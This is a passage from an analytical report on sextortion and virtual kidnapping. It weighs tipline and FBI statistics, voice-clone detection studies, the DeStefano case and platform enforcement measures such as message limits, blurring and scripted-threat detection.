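For 2025, NCMEC still describes the familiar pattern, in which a teenage boy sends a nude to an offender who is using a fake account. In principle, better fake accounts and more offenders could account for all of the growth, even if no offender faked a nude of a victim.

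### The IWF's two growth figures

According to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), 34% of the reports Report Remove acted on in 2025 (394 of 1,175) involved extortion, up from 23% in 2024. A summary on the IWF's website of The Guardian's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) presents that 34% as an increase on the previous year instead of a share of reports. Elsewhere, the growth in UK extortion reports in 2025 is given as 127%.

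The 127% is a real growth figure. It covers reports that reached the IWF by any route and compares 397 extortion reports in 2025 with about 175 in 2024. (That 397 happens to equal the number of Report Remove reports with suspected fakes in 2025, but the two counts measure different things.)

Extortion cases handled by Report Remove alone probably grew faster. The service acted on 642 reports in 2024, of which 23%, or about 148, involved extortion. The rise to 394 is therefore an increase of roughly 165%. About half of that increase would have happened even if extortion had stayed at 23% of cases, because the service acted on many more reports overall. Shaun Friel, the director of Childline, welcomed greater awareness of the service and children's growing willingness to ask for help.

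Some of the rise from 23% to 34% in the share of reports that involve extortion could come from police referrals. The IWF had worked with police to refer more children to the service, and a child who goes to the police about a nude may well be facing a threat. The general publicity would not obviously raise that share.

Half-year figures show more precisely when the growth happened. Police Professional's *Child sexual extortion cases in the UK soar by 70%* reports them for the first halves of 2024 and 2025, and subtracting these from the annual totals gives the figures for the second halves.

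| Period | Extortion reports confirmed by the IWF |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 89 |
| July to December 2024 | About 86 |
| January to June 2025 | 153 |
| July to December 2025 | About 244 |
| January to June 2026 | More than 394 (Report Remove only) |

Reports were flat during 2024 and then grew by at least half in every six-month period. Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 totals from the three-year total of 748 leaves about 176 reports for 2023, so the growth seems to have begun in 2025. That change is much sharper than any in NCMEC's figures, and it is too large to attribute to publicity without evidence of a huge campaign.

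In the first half of 2026, extortion reports and reports of suspected fakes both came in at about twice the 2025 rate. Fakes may have contributed to the growth in extortion reports. If they were driving it, their share of extortion cases should be rising, but these totals don't show that because they grew at a similar pace.

Offenders were still sending more and more threats up to mid-2026. If widespread fakes had made extortion unprofitable, the number of threats would have levelled off, but neither country's figures show this. Offenders may have been earning less from each threat, but evidently not so little that most of them gave up.

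### Public figures, officials and women in Iraq

Individual cases can reveal new kinds of victim before such cases are common enough to affect the totals. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Used in Extortion Attempt Against Arab Artist* (2026) reports that an unknown person demanded $50,000 from the Iraqi-Tunisian artist Zahraa Ben Mime to keep an explicit deepfake video private. No real video existed. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for the details.

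The $50,000 demand was almost 17 times the $3,000 demanded from Elijah Heacock, which suggests that the offender chose the artist carefully. Her fame made her easy to depict because she had many public photos and videos, but so do millions of people who could never raise $50,000. Fame also gave her a reputation to lose and perhaps the money to protect it.

Officials are attractive targets for similar reasons. In 2024, politicians and public servants in Singapore received extortion letters. An official usually has a portrait online and a public work address, and a sexual scandal could end their career. Because an offender can approach officials without talking to them first, they are a better example of a newly exposed group than teenagers who already talk to strangers. But an offender can pick officials from a staff list, so we can infer little from their exposure about the risk to someone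 with an ordinary job and a holiday photo.

Iraq's Interior Ministry dealt with 864 cases of electronic extortion in the first nine months of 2026, and 763 of them (88%) involved women, Rudaw reported. The ministry had earlier said that women accounted for 70% of reported cases and that most victims were between 15 and 35, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq detains 40 in crackdown on online extortion and defamation*. The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of case, but they don't suggest that victims are becoming more representative of Iraqi internet users.

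CaraComp's *Deepfake Attacks* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports a much higher number, 36,000 complaints to a platform called Ameen, and contrasts it with 909 police cases in 2026. The post credits the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News through another site that republished the story, so the number is third-hand. The post doesn't give the period the complaints cover or indicate how many involved a deepfake.

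The gap between 36,000 and 909 could mean that few complaints become police cases, that many complaints concern something other than blackmail, or that the two counts cover different periods. CaraComp treats the gap as a sign that victims stay silent, but people who complain to a platform have not stayed silent. The number is not a reliable estimate of how many Iraqi women have faced extortion with fakes.

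A 2024 ministry figure is easier to trace. Shafaq News' *The new blackmail in Iraq* reported that the ministry's community police received more than 13,000 complaints of digital harassment and blackmail that year, many involving altered content. This total also combines blackmail with other harassment, and "many" could be a small fraction of 13,000. Shafaq News' *Iraq acts on cybercrimes with new minutes-access system* reported that officials believe AI is behind a sharp rise in the blackmail of women, and mentioned fabricated videos, cloned voices and manipulated images.

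The EU's asylum agency (EUAA) describes men who threaten to publish an incriminating photo of an Iraqi woman, which may be AI-manipulated, unless she does what they want. Iraqi women are especially vulnerable, according to the agency, because many people see publication as an attack on the family's honour as well as on the woman. With a manipulated photo, an offender can make a powerful threat even against a woman who has never sent anyone a nude.

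This makes Iraqi women the most likely example of a large group whose risk has risen because of fakes. Even so, offenders seem to choose them based on how much exposure would harm them. According to Alsumaria's *في العراق.. القبض على 1600 متهم بالابتزاز الإلكتروني*, Iraq's National Security Service arrested about 1,600 people for electronic extortion in 2026 and broke up organised networks that targeted women, underage girls, employees and politicians. Some of the networks operated inside universities and schools, where offenders could learn about their victims from people who knew them.

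## Whether cloned voices extend extortion to families

A virtual kidnapper demands ransom for a relative nobody has taken, relying on the target's fear for that relative. A mother with no secret to protect may still pay to save her daughter.

To exploit that fear with a cloned voice, an offender needs a recording of the daughter's voice and must know who her mother is and how to phone her. If half of all young people had a usable recording online, and an offender could trace a parent's number for a third of those, only one in six young people would have a voice worth cloning. But the mother can be at risk even if she has never posted anything, and making her own accounts private won't protect her.

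A caller who uses a cloned voice to fake a daughter's kidnapping loses leverage once her mother speaks to her, while an extortionist with a nude picture still has the picture a month later. The mother also has nothing to be ashamed of, so she has less reason than a sextortion victim to hide the call from people who could help.

Much of the discussion of voice cloning concerns a different fraud, in which a caller tells a grandmother that he is her grandson and needs bail or help after an accident. The caller deceives her but doesn't threaten her, so this isn't extortion. It also requires a more capable clone, because the fake grandson has to hold a conversation, while in a virtual kidnapping the relative's voice may only need to cry out before a stranger takes over the call.

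### Virtual kidnapping before voice cloning

*FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller* (Jakobs, 2017) describes a change in virtual kidnapping, which police had by then known about for at least two decades. The callers, mostly prisoners in Mexico, used to pick particular people, such as doctors, or call only Spanish speakers. In 2015 they began calling in English and dialling hundreds of numbers in a chosen city. Whoever answered heard a woman screaming for help, probably in a recording. Victims often called out a child's name, which the caller then used. The ransom was usually $2,000 or less.

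Erik Arbuthnot, an FBI agent who investigated these calls, said the fraud worked only when the person who answered had a daughter who was not at home. Most people soon found their daughter or hung up. His investigation identified more than 80 victims in four states, who lost over $87,000 in total, or roughly $1,100 each. In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017), a police captain counted at least 250 calls to Los Angeles residents and losses of about $114,000, or about $460 a call. The true average was probably much lower, since people who hang up on a strange call seldom report it.

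Offenders in this crime went from targeting selected victims to targeting almost anyone with a phone several years before voice cloning was cheap, and to do so they needed only to speak English and have a recording and plenty of time.

Some callers still timed their calls, using social media to learn when someone would be out of contact, for instance because a student had posted about a long exam, according to KSAT's *FBI: Virtual kidnapping scam growing, spreading across United States* (2017). Arbuthnot said they also favoured wealthy area codes.

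KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'* describes a Los Angeles woman, identified as Sara, who heard screaming, said one of her daughters' names, and stayed on the phone for nearly eight hours. During the call her daughter texted "did you pay it?", meaning a college bill, but Sara thought she meant the ransom. Sara's own texts did not go through. She had wired thousands of dollars by the time her daughter called to check in. Sara told KQED it had never entered her mind that the kidnapping wasn't real, though the callers had probably never heard her daughter speak.

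### What a clone adds and what it costs

A caller who has cloned a daughter's voice doesn't have to hope that the person who answers has a daughter, or wait for them to say her name. The cloned voice can speak instead of only screaming, and it can sound like her. But cloning her voice doesn't make her harder to reach, so her family can still try to call her.

Cloning a voice is cheap and requires little audio. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month, and cloned each speaker's voice from answers to two prompts. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned voices from recordings that averaged about 12 seconds. Consumer Reports examined six free or cheap services and found that many did not ask customers to identify themselves or show that the speaker had consented.

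Someone still has to match a recording to a parent and a phone number, which takes more work than dialling numbers in sequence. Suppose a cold call takes two minutes and one in 250 leads to a payment, so each payment takes a little over eight hours of calling. If preparing a clone adds 30 minutes per family, about 6.4% of the prepared calls must succeed to match that return, or the ransoms must be larger. If software cut the preparation to one minute, a success rate of 0.6% would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why cheap cloning doesn't necessarily make every family with a public video worth calling. Until the research also takes little time, cloning favours offenders who select particular families over those who call at random.

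### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Barrington and her co-authors recorded 220 people and cloned their voices. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They were not told that some voices might be AI-generated. Tang and Groh ran a similar test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures.

| What listeners heard | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all responses) |
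|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, clones passed as the same speaker less often than real recordings did, but much more often than another person's voice did. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from different interviews and podcasts, which probably explains why their listeners often failed to match two genuine clips of the same person. A distressed relative on the phone would also sound different from usual.

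A parent learns little from hearing the right voice. In Tang and Groh's test, a real voice was only about 1.2 times as likely as a clone to pass. If a parent thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that a kidnapping was real, and the only alternative was a clone, recognising the voice should raise that chance to about 1.2 in 100. A frightened parent is likely to treat the voice as much stronger evidence.

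Listeners do somewhat better when they know to listen for fakes, but most people answering a phone call aren't expecting one. In Barrington's second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, and did better with longer clips.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts from bank, tax and prize scams instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 participants classified 16 clips and were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, which the AI voices also had, so these familiar signs of a human speaker can mislead people. The study was very small, with only two human speakers, and it doesn't show whether someone would mistake a clone for their own child, because its AI voices were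 stock voices rather than clones.

The main gap in this evidence is that parents know their children's voices far better than the participants knew the voices in these tests. Even with public figures, Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of trials. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues also used unfamiliar voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), and they suggest that clones may be less convincing when the listener knows the speaker well. A pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), is consistent with this, because participants gave lower similarity scores to the voices of people they knew than to those of strangers.

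Familiarity can also help the offender. Earlier research reviewed by Tang and Groh found that people often hear two recordings of one speaker as two different people, but less often when they know the speaker. A mother who has heard her daughter tired, ill or on a bad line may explain away a flaw that a stranger would notice. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised the person behind a familiar cloned voice, though they also compared it with the original. Clones may work less well on some families, since listeners in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals.

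None of these studies tested listeners under threat. A parent who could spot a cloned voice in a quiet room might not do so while a caller is threatening to hurt her child.

### The call to Jennifer DeStefano

The best-known case took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 20 January 2023. Karimi writes in *'Mom, these bad men have me'* that Jennifer DeStefano answered a call from an unknown number and heard a girl sobbing and saying she had messed up. DeStefano believed it was her 15-year-old daughter Brianna, who was away training for a ski race. A man came on the line, threatened to drug and rape the girl, and demanded $1 million, which he later lowered to $50,000.

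DeStefano was outside a dance studio and ran in to get help. Another mother called the emergency services, and the dispatcher immediately recognised the call as a common scam. The mother told DeStefano, who didn't believe her because the crying sounded just like Brianna. Others used a second phone to look for Brianna, and after several minutes someone handed DeStefano a phone with Brianna on the line, safe in bed. DeStefano had not paid anything.

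In June 2023 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The witness list on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) page calls her "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", but nobody had established that the caller used AI. Police had not verified it, according to Karimi, and CBN's *'Parent's Worst Nightmare'* adds that they treated the call as a likely prank and did not investigate.

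DeStefano's certainty is weak evidence for a clone, since Arbuthnot had described victims years earlier who were just as certain when callers played them recordings. The sobbing helped to convince DeStefano, even though she told Karimi that Brianna was not a screamer and tended to contain her feelings. Her memory that the voice answered her is better evidence, because an ordinary recording could not have done that. But a live accomplice could have, and a parent who already fears an accident may mistake any crying girl for her daughter.

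Hany Farid, one of Barrington's co-authors, told Karimi that as far as he knew, the software of the time could not clone the voice of a terrified child, though he did not rule it out. There is less reason for that doubt now. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) tested emotional Mandarin speech in AI-generated voices and found no significant difference in how accurately listeners identified fear in familiar and unfamiliar voices. But fearful speech is different from sobbing or screaming, and progress by 2026 is little evidence of what a caller could do in January 2023.

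It is also unclear where a caller would have got a sample of Brianna's voice. She had a public Instagram account with videos from her ski races, but her mother said most of her followers were friends and family. The case shows that people can believe a voice over a correct warning from someone nearby, whether or not AI produced the voice.

### Altered photos as proof of life

Virtual kidnappers also use pictures. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (5 December 2025) describes offenders who text a family, claim to have kidnapped a relative, and send a photo or video as proof. The offenders make this false proof by altering pictures from social media or other public sources. The FBI did not say how many families had received such pictures or whether offenders made them with AI, and ordinary editing could produce some of them.

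Here offenders alter an ordinary public photo of someone to extort that person's family. A close look often reveals mistakes, such as a missing tattoo or wrong body proportions, but the offenders sometimes set the picture to disappear before the family can study it.

Texting saves labour because one offender can threaten several families at once, but it leaves the family's phone free to call the relative. The FBI warns people who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them with false information. These families are unusually exposed because they cannot disprove the claim by calling, and their posts identify the missing person and often include a photo and a contact number. An offender who answers such posts is choosing victims very carefully, even though altering the photo took little effort.

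### What the FBI's figures can show

The FBI's internet crime centre received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $122.5 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The report's tables do not list virtual kidnapping separately. The FBI does give separate figures for sextortion, which it counted in more than 75,000 submissions.

| Age | Extortion complaints | Extortion losses | Average loss per complaint | Sextortion submissions |
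|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 13,110 | $1.7 million | $130 | 11,316 |
| 20 to 29 | 26,963 | $12.2 million | $450 | 22,061 |
| 30 to 39 | 15,866 | $15.0 million | $940 | 11,855 |
| 40 to 49 | 11,279 | $13.4 million | $1,190 | 7,791 |
| 50 to 59 | 7,841 | $15.7 million | $2,000 | 5,139 |
| 60 and over | 9,111 | $54.3 million | $5,960 | 6,121 |

If the FBI filed every sextortion submission as extortion, only about 14,000 extortion complaints involved other threats, from physical harm to criminal prosecution. These would include virtual kidnappings. On the same assumption, people over 60 made about 3,000 of these other complaints and lost an average of $13,000. An FBI spokesperson told Karimi in 2023 that families lost an average of $11,000 in a virtual kidnapping. The two averages are close, but many other kinds of threat could produce a similar figure.

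Extortion complaints from people over 60 fell from 12,618 in 2024 to 9,111 in 2025, while their losses more than doubled. This pattern would appear if offenders called fewer people but prepared better, or if a few very large losses unrelated to cloned voices raised the total.

Some virtual kidnappings may be counted as confidence and romance fraud instead of extortion, because each complaint gets only one crime type. The FBI's category for confidence and romance fraud covers any scheme that plays on a victim's "heartstrings", including calls from fake grandchildren. Within that category, the FBI reports losses of more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, but it doesn't separate callers who made threats from those who only asked for help.

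The FBI also labels some complaints "AI related", which means only that the complaint mentions AI. In 2025 the label applied to 1,764 extortion complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $2.9 million. This count can include victims who wrongly suspected a clone and miss those who never suspected a real one. The true share of extortion that involved AI, or cloned voices in particular, could therefore be higher or lower than 2%. The FBI did not record the label for people over 60 in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare for that group. Karimi wrote in 2023 that the FBI had not noticed any increase in virtual kidnappings since AI tools became common.

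### Mass calls and chosen families

A live virtual kidnapping takes a lot of work. DeStefano's caller had to bargain, change his plan for collecting the money and keep making threats while she stalled. Sara's callers kept this up for most of a working day. A caller can do this to only one family at a time, so he has a reason to choose families who can pay.

The caller also has to collect the ransom before anyone reaches the relative. Fox News' *FBI warns of virtual kidnapping scams* quotes the FBI's Albuquerque office as saying that success "depends on speed and fear". Families are therefore better targets when the relative is travelling, asleep or in an exam, which is why the FBI advises people not to post about upcoming trips.

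Automated callers could remove the first limit. Software can already win people's trust in text conversations, and Bhatti and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which an automated phone system extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. Paying a ransom is a much bigger step than giving away information, but software that could extract both would let one offender threaten thousands of families at once.

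Automated calls would not remove the second limit, because a daughter who answers her phone can still end the fraud. But the limit would matter less to the offender, because a failed automated call costs almost nothing and, among thousands of families, some will have a relative who is out of reach. Arbuthnot made the same point about human callers in 2017, saying that with hundreds of calls the crime "will eventually work".

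Automation could therefore bring back the indiscriminate calling of 2015, with more convincing voices. Such a change would be slow to show up in the FBI's figures, because they don't count virtual kidnappings separately. For now, the known cases give no good evidence that voice cloning has put a wider range of families at risk than cold-calling already had.

### Code words and calling back

The FBI recommends trying to contact the relative before paying anything, and agreeing on a code word that only the family knows. Neither requires anyone to judge whether a voice is real, which is an advantage because teaching people to listen more carefully doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech, but the listeners became no better at telling it from real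 speech.

Reaching the relative ended the calls to both DeStefano and Sara. A correct explanation had not convinced DeStefano, but hearing Brianna on another phone did, probably because it left nothing to argue about. Other people had to reach Brianna on a second phone because the caller kept DeStefano on the line. Sara was working at home, and neither her texts nor her daughter's puzzling message helped her. A parent alone with one phone may have to hang up to call the relative, which feels very dangerous to someone who believes the threat.

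A parent who can't reach the relative still doesn't know whether the kidnapping is real, because offenders look for times when the relative is unreachable. A code word is most useful then, because it can expose a false claim even when the relative is on a plane, for example. But the parent has to remember to ask for it, and the caller can refuse. When DeStefano demanded to speak to her daughter, the man refused. A refusal should make a parent suspicious, but a frightened parent may think that a real kidnapper would refuse too, or that a terrified child could forget the word.

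Neither woman ended her call with a code word, and two cases are too few to tell how often people would manage to use one under such pressure. The FBI spokesperson who spoke to Karimi called virtual kidnapping "an easy crime to thwart" for people who know in advance what to do. Sara and DeStefano did not know, and DeStefano had never heard of the scam. Families also have to share the code word with whoever is likely to get the call, including a grandparent who has never posted anything online and may not think the advice applies to them.

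## Whether platform enforcement reduces victimization

An extortionist usually finds and threatens a victim through social media or messaging apps, so the companies that run them can protect users at both stages. These companies mostly report how many accounts they remove and how many teenagers use their safety settings. Neither number shows whether extortion has fallen. Removals could double because a company got better at finding offenders or because the number of offenders grew.

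An enforcement measure works if fewer people become victims than would have without it. The count of victims must come from a source other than the platform's own enforcement, such as a survey. None of the company figures below meets that standard, but we can still work out which stage of the extortion each measure interrupts and whether it would help against a fake image.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Against luring | Against a fake image |
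|---|---|---|---|
| Removing offenders' accounts | Contact and threat | Helps until the offender returns | Same |
| Limiting strangers' messages | Contact | Helps if the platform knows the stranger is an adult | Same |
| Hiding friend and follower lists | Mainly the threat | Takes away names the offender could use | Same |
| Blurring nude images | Getting leverage | May stop the victim sending a picture | Little or no help |
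| Detecting scripted threats | Threat | Helps where software can examine the messages | Same |

### Removing offenders' accounts

In July 2024, Meta announced that it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria that were involved in financial sextortion. It removed them at the end of May, according to AFP's *Instagram removed 63,000 accounts tied to financial sextortion* (2024). Akinwotu (2024) reports in *Meta takes down thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts linked to sextortion* that about 20 people ran one network of 2,500 accounts. Meta also removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts, pages and groups that gave tips on running scams.

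That network had about 125 accounts per person. At the same rate, about 500 people would have run all 63,000, though the number could be much higher if the network was unusually large. Someone who already runs a hundred accounts can probably open more, so a removal may only delay them. Closing the groups that taught beginners could have a more lasting effect.

Meta said the Instagram accounts it removed "targeted primarily adult men in the US", according to DW's *Meta removes Instagram accounts running sextortion scams* (2024). AFP reported that Meta also said the accounts had mostly failed. The number of people who paid may therefore have been far smaller than the number of accounts, although Meta might not have seen payments made elsewhere.

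We cannot tell from tipline figures whether Meta's removal of the accounts helped. NCMEC received 13,842 financial sextortion reports in the first half of 2024, according to *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, the US Senate testimony of the head of its exploited children division (Coffren, 2025). In the second half, just after the removal, it received between about 19,000 and 22,000, depending on which of its totals for the year is right. But the removed accounts mainly targeted adults, whom NCMEC does not count. The REPORT Act, which required companies to report enticement, also became law in the same month as the removal. Without the removal, reports might have risen even more.

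### Limits on strangers' messages

In 2021 Meta stopped adults from starting private chats on Instagram and Messenger with teenagers they weren't connected to, according to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026). It also announced that new accounts for under-16s in the US would be private by default, but only encouraged existing users of that age to switch. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers.

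Default settings matter because few people turn on optional ones. An optional reminder to stop scrolling had an adoption rate of 1.8%, according to internal documents shown at a 2026 trial and reported by SBS. Meta says that 97% of the 13- to 15-year-olds it has enrolled in Teen Accounts have kept the default restrictions. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, which probably explains part of the difference. Meta's figure doesn't measure how many of these teenagers have since faced extortion.

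The 2021 limits did not prevent the wave of financial sextortion that began in 2022, much of it on Instagram. According to Thorn, this is because many offenders use fake accounts that pose as other children, or accounts hacked from real children, so rules about adults don't apply to them. The limits may have prevented other cases. They are probably better at stopping adults who don't hide their age than at stopping strangers who pose as teenagers to get money from boys.

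Some of Instagram's own features connected adults with children. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal document from June 2019 which found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee blamed the feature that suggests people a user may know for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Both figures predate the 2021 limits, and neither is specific to extortion.

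Education Week (2026) reported that in August 2026 the court ordered Meta to stop recommending children's accounts to adults and to bar adults from messaging minors who are not their friends or followers. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the judge did not require strict age verification and left that decision to the legislature. An adult posing as a teenager may therefore still evade these restrictions.

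A lawsuit filed in December 2025 over the deaths of teenagers who had faced sextortion on Instagram alleges that making teenagers' accounts private by default would have prevented an estimated 5.4 million unwanted direct messages a day. *Social Media and Sextortion*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Social Media Victims Law Center, reports this allegation. Most unwanted messages are not extortion, however, and in the Australian survey people with private accounts had experienced extortion only somewhat less often than people with public ones.

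These limits matter at least as much when the image is fake, because the first message may already contain the threat, and blocking it may prevent the offence.

### Hidden friend and follower lists

Coffren told the Senate that offenders often send a child details of the child's friends or family to show whom they will contact. Offenders can get those names from a visible follower list, whether the image is real or fake. Without the names, an offender can still threaten to post the image publicly, but most of the leaks that victims reported went to people they knew.

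In the earlier inequality, hiding the friend list lowers *r*, the amount by which paying reduces the chance of a release. An offender who cannot find a victim's friends cannot send them the picture even if the victim refuses to pay. If hiding the list halved the chance of release from 6% to 3%, the most it could be worth paying to avoid $1,000 of harm would fall from $60 to $30. But this changes what victims are willing to pay only if they know the offender lacks the names, and a frightened teenager may assume the offender has them.

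Hiding friend lists may also make luring harder. Coffren said that victims often believe at first that they are talking to someone connected to them through mutual friends. A stranger who cannot see a boy's friends has less information to use in creating that impression.

Hiding a user's follower list only from strangers gives weak protection, because a boy may accept the offender as a follower before anything seems wrong. Offenders can also find names in comments, tagged photos and school team pages. Still, hiding the list is one of the few measures that could weaken threats involving both real and fake images without requiring anyone to read private messages. The number of cases it prevents is unknown.

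### Blurring and blocking nude images

Instagram began blurring nude images in teenagers' messages in September 2024. That was about six years after an internal email exchange on the problem, according to *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026), a summary of a court filing published by the security company Malwarebytes. Apple's similar feature for iMessage and FaceTime video messages is on by default for under-18s if the device has their correct age.

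Blurring the pictures that offenders send could interrupt the most common way they obtain real images. Of the CyberTipline reports that described how the offender got the image, 70% showed signs that the child had sent one in response to a picture from the offender. A blurred picture with a warning gives the child a moment to reconsider, though some children may look anyway.

The New Mexico court went further and ordered Meta to prevent minors from sending or receiving nude images that violate its policies, according to KANW (2026). Minors can't ignore a block as easily as a blur, but a boy who trusts the person he is talking to may agree to use another app.

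Blurring nude images and warning users about sending them do not stop an offender from making a fake elsewhere. The warnings do not help someone who never sent a nude. Blurring hides the fake from the victim, but the offender can still describe the picture and make the threat in the accompanying message.

A block on receiving nudes could still help these victims by making it harder to send a fake to their classmates on that platform, although the offender could send it to parents and other adults.

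Measures against luring remain worthwhile because most known cases still involve real images. Coffren testified that in the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 75 reports from the public of financial sextortion involving generative AI. NCMEC received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in the same period, but that total also includes reports from companies, so 75 is a minimum for the number involving AI.

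### Detecting scripted threats

Financial sextortionists reuse their wording. Thorn found threats that appeared word for word in at least four different reports. Software can estimate how likely a message is to belong to such a script and pass suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Because the software examines the words, it works equally well whether the offender has a real image, a fake one or none.

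Australia's regulator required seven companies to explain how they had used language analysis of this kind between July and December 2025. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* summarises their answers:

| Company | Where it used language analysis to find sextortion |
|---|---|
| Meta | Instagram, Facebook and Threads, but in private messages only when users reported them |
| WhatsApp | Public channels and reported messages |
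| Snap | Reported material only |
| Google | YouTube, but not its messaging or video-call services |
| Microsoft | Xbox, but not Teams |
| Apple | Not on iMessage |
| Discord | Nowhere, after ending a trial |

The tools were therefore mostly missing from private messages, where extortionists make their threats. Meta had started using large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's private messages without waiting for a report, and had recently begun extending this to sextortion. eSafety said in July 2026 that its investigators kept seeing the same scripts and images across multiple scams. The commissioner said that platforms had not responded adequately even when her office gave them evidence and guidance.

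Discord said it had ended its trial because the tool was not accurate enough. When extortion is rare, even a tool with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 involves extortion, and that a tool catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. Only about one flagged conversation in 12 would then involve extortion.

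Detection also has to be fast. A victim may pay within hours, but the average time between an incident and a platform's report to NCMEC was seven days in the last two years of Thorn's data. A report that arrives a week later cannot stop the first payment, though it can help the police identify the offender and may protect the next victim.

Snap instead warns teenagers when a message comes from certain risky accounts, such as those that other users have blocked or reported. Of the Australian teenagers who received a warning, 99.64% went on to view the message and 0.30% clicked to report or block the sender. The teenagers may have ignored good advice, or most of the senders may have been harmless. The 0.30% also excludes any teenagers who read the message and stayed safe by not replying.

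### What platforms report, and how late

User reports are a poor substitute for detection because many victims never report. Thorn cites an earlier survey in which only 43% of 13- to 17-year-olds who had experienced blackmail or threats reported it to a platform. Some services also make reporting difficult. According to eSafety, victims could not report a threat within iMessage if nobody had sent an image there. This excluded people whose extortionist was bluffing or had obtained the picture on another service. Google Messages received no reports of child sexual exploitation from users worldwide during the six months.

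Companies also differ in how much they report to NCMEC. Thorn compared the number of sextortion reports each platform filed with how often the public named that platform in their own reports.

| Platform | Reports filed by the platform per week | Mentions by the public per week | Reports filed per mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 129.6 | 0.6 | 204 |
| Instagram | 283.9 | 17.9 | 16 |
| Discord | 3.1 | 0.4 | 8 |
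| Snapchat | 65.1 | 16.0 | 4 |
| WhatsApp | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Wizz | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Instagram filed 57% of all platform reports, but the public named Snapchat almost as often as Instagram. If Snapchat had filed as many reports per public mention as Instagram, it would have sent about 254 a week instead of 65. The comparison is rough because Meta sometimes files a single report about conduct on several of its services, which lowers WhatsApp's figure, and Wizz is a French company that may report elsewhere. Still, ranking platforms by the reports they file would make those that search hardest for extortion seem the most dangerous.

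The New Mexico Attorney General's complaint against Snap quotes internal messages suggesting that the company knew of many more cases than it reported. By November 2022, employees were discussing 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month, while Snap's reports to NCMEC averaged 65 a week, or about 280 a month. The figures are not directly comparable, because the user reports could include adults, duplicates and mistakes, and the 280 is an average over three years. Former safety staff also complained of "pushback" from managers when they tried to add protections, according to WTOP's *Details from New Mexico's lawsuit against Snap show site failed to act* (2024). These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit.

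Snap's reporting later increased, and in the first half of 2024 it reported far more than any other platform (Halliday, 2025, *FBI and NSPCC alarmed at ‘shocking’ rise in online sextortion of children*). Extortion may have grown on Snapchat, but the company could also have become better at finding and reporting it.

Reporting delays can distort the totals too. In the second half of 2022, Instagram and Facebook usually reported sextortion within days. By August 2023, their median delay had passed a month. A growing delay pushes reports into later months, so the monthly count falls even if offenders are as active as before. The count recovers once the delay stops growing.

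This is why Thorn attributed the early 2023 dip in the two platforms' reports mainly to slower processing. Someone looking only at the totals that June could easily have credited Meta's safety measures with a large reduction in extortion.

A longer fall in reports can also be misleading. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports of all kinds in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. A new way of bundling reports about the same viral material explained part of the drop, but not the remaining 7 million or so. Coffren attributed those to a handful of platforms that reported less and to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages.

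US law requires companies to report child exploitation they know about, but does not require them to look for it. According to NCMEC, just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered with the CyberTipline filed a report in 2025, and five of them accounted for over three-quarters of the total. More than 10% of industry reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened.

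### How offenders move between platforms

Offenders often contact a victim on one service and make the threat on another. eSafety received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. People who reported where contact began most often named the dating app Tinder (162 complaints), followed by Instagram (73) and Grindr (60). Complainants most often reported receiving the threat on WhatsApp (596) or Telegram (547). Complainants under 18 most often met the offender on TikTok and received the threat on Telegram, iMessage or Snapchat.

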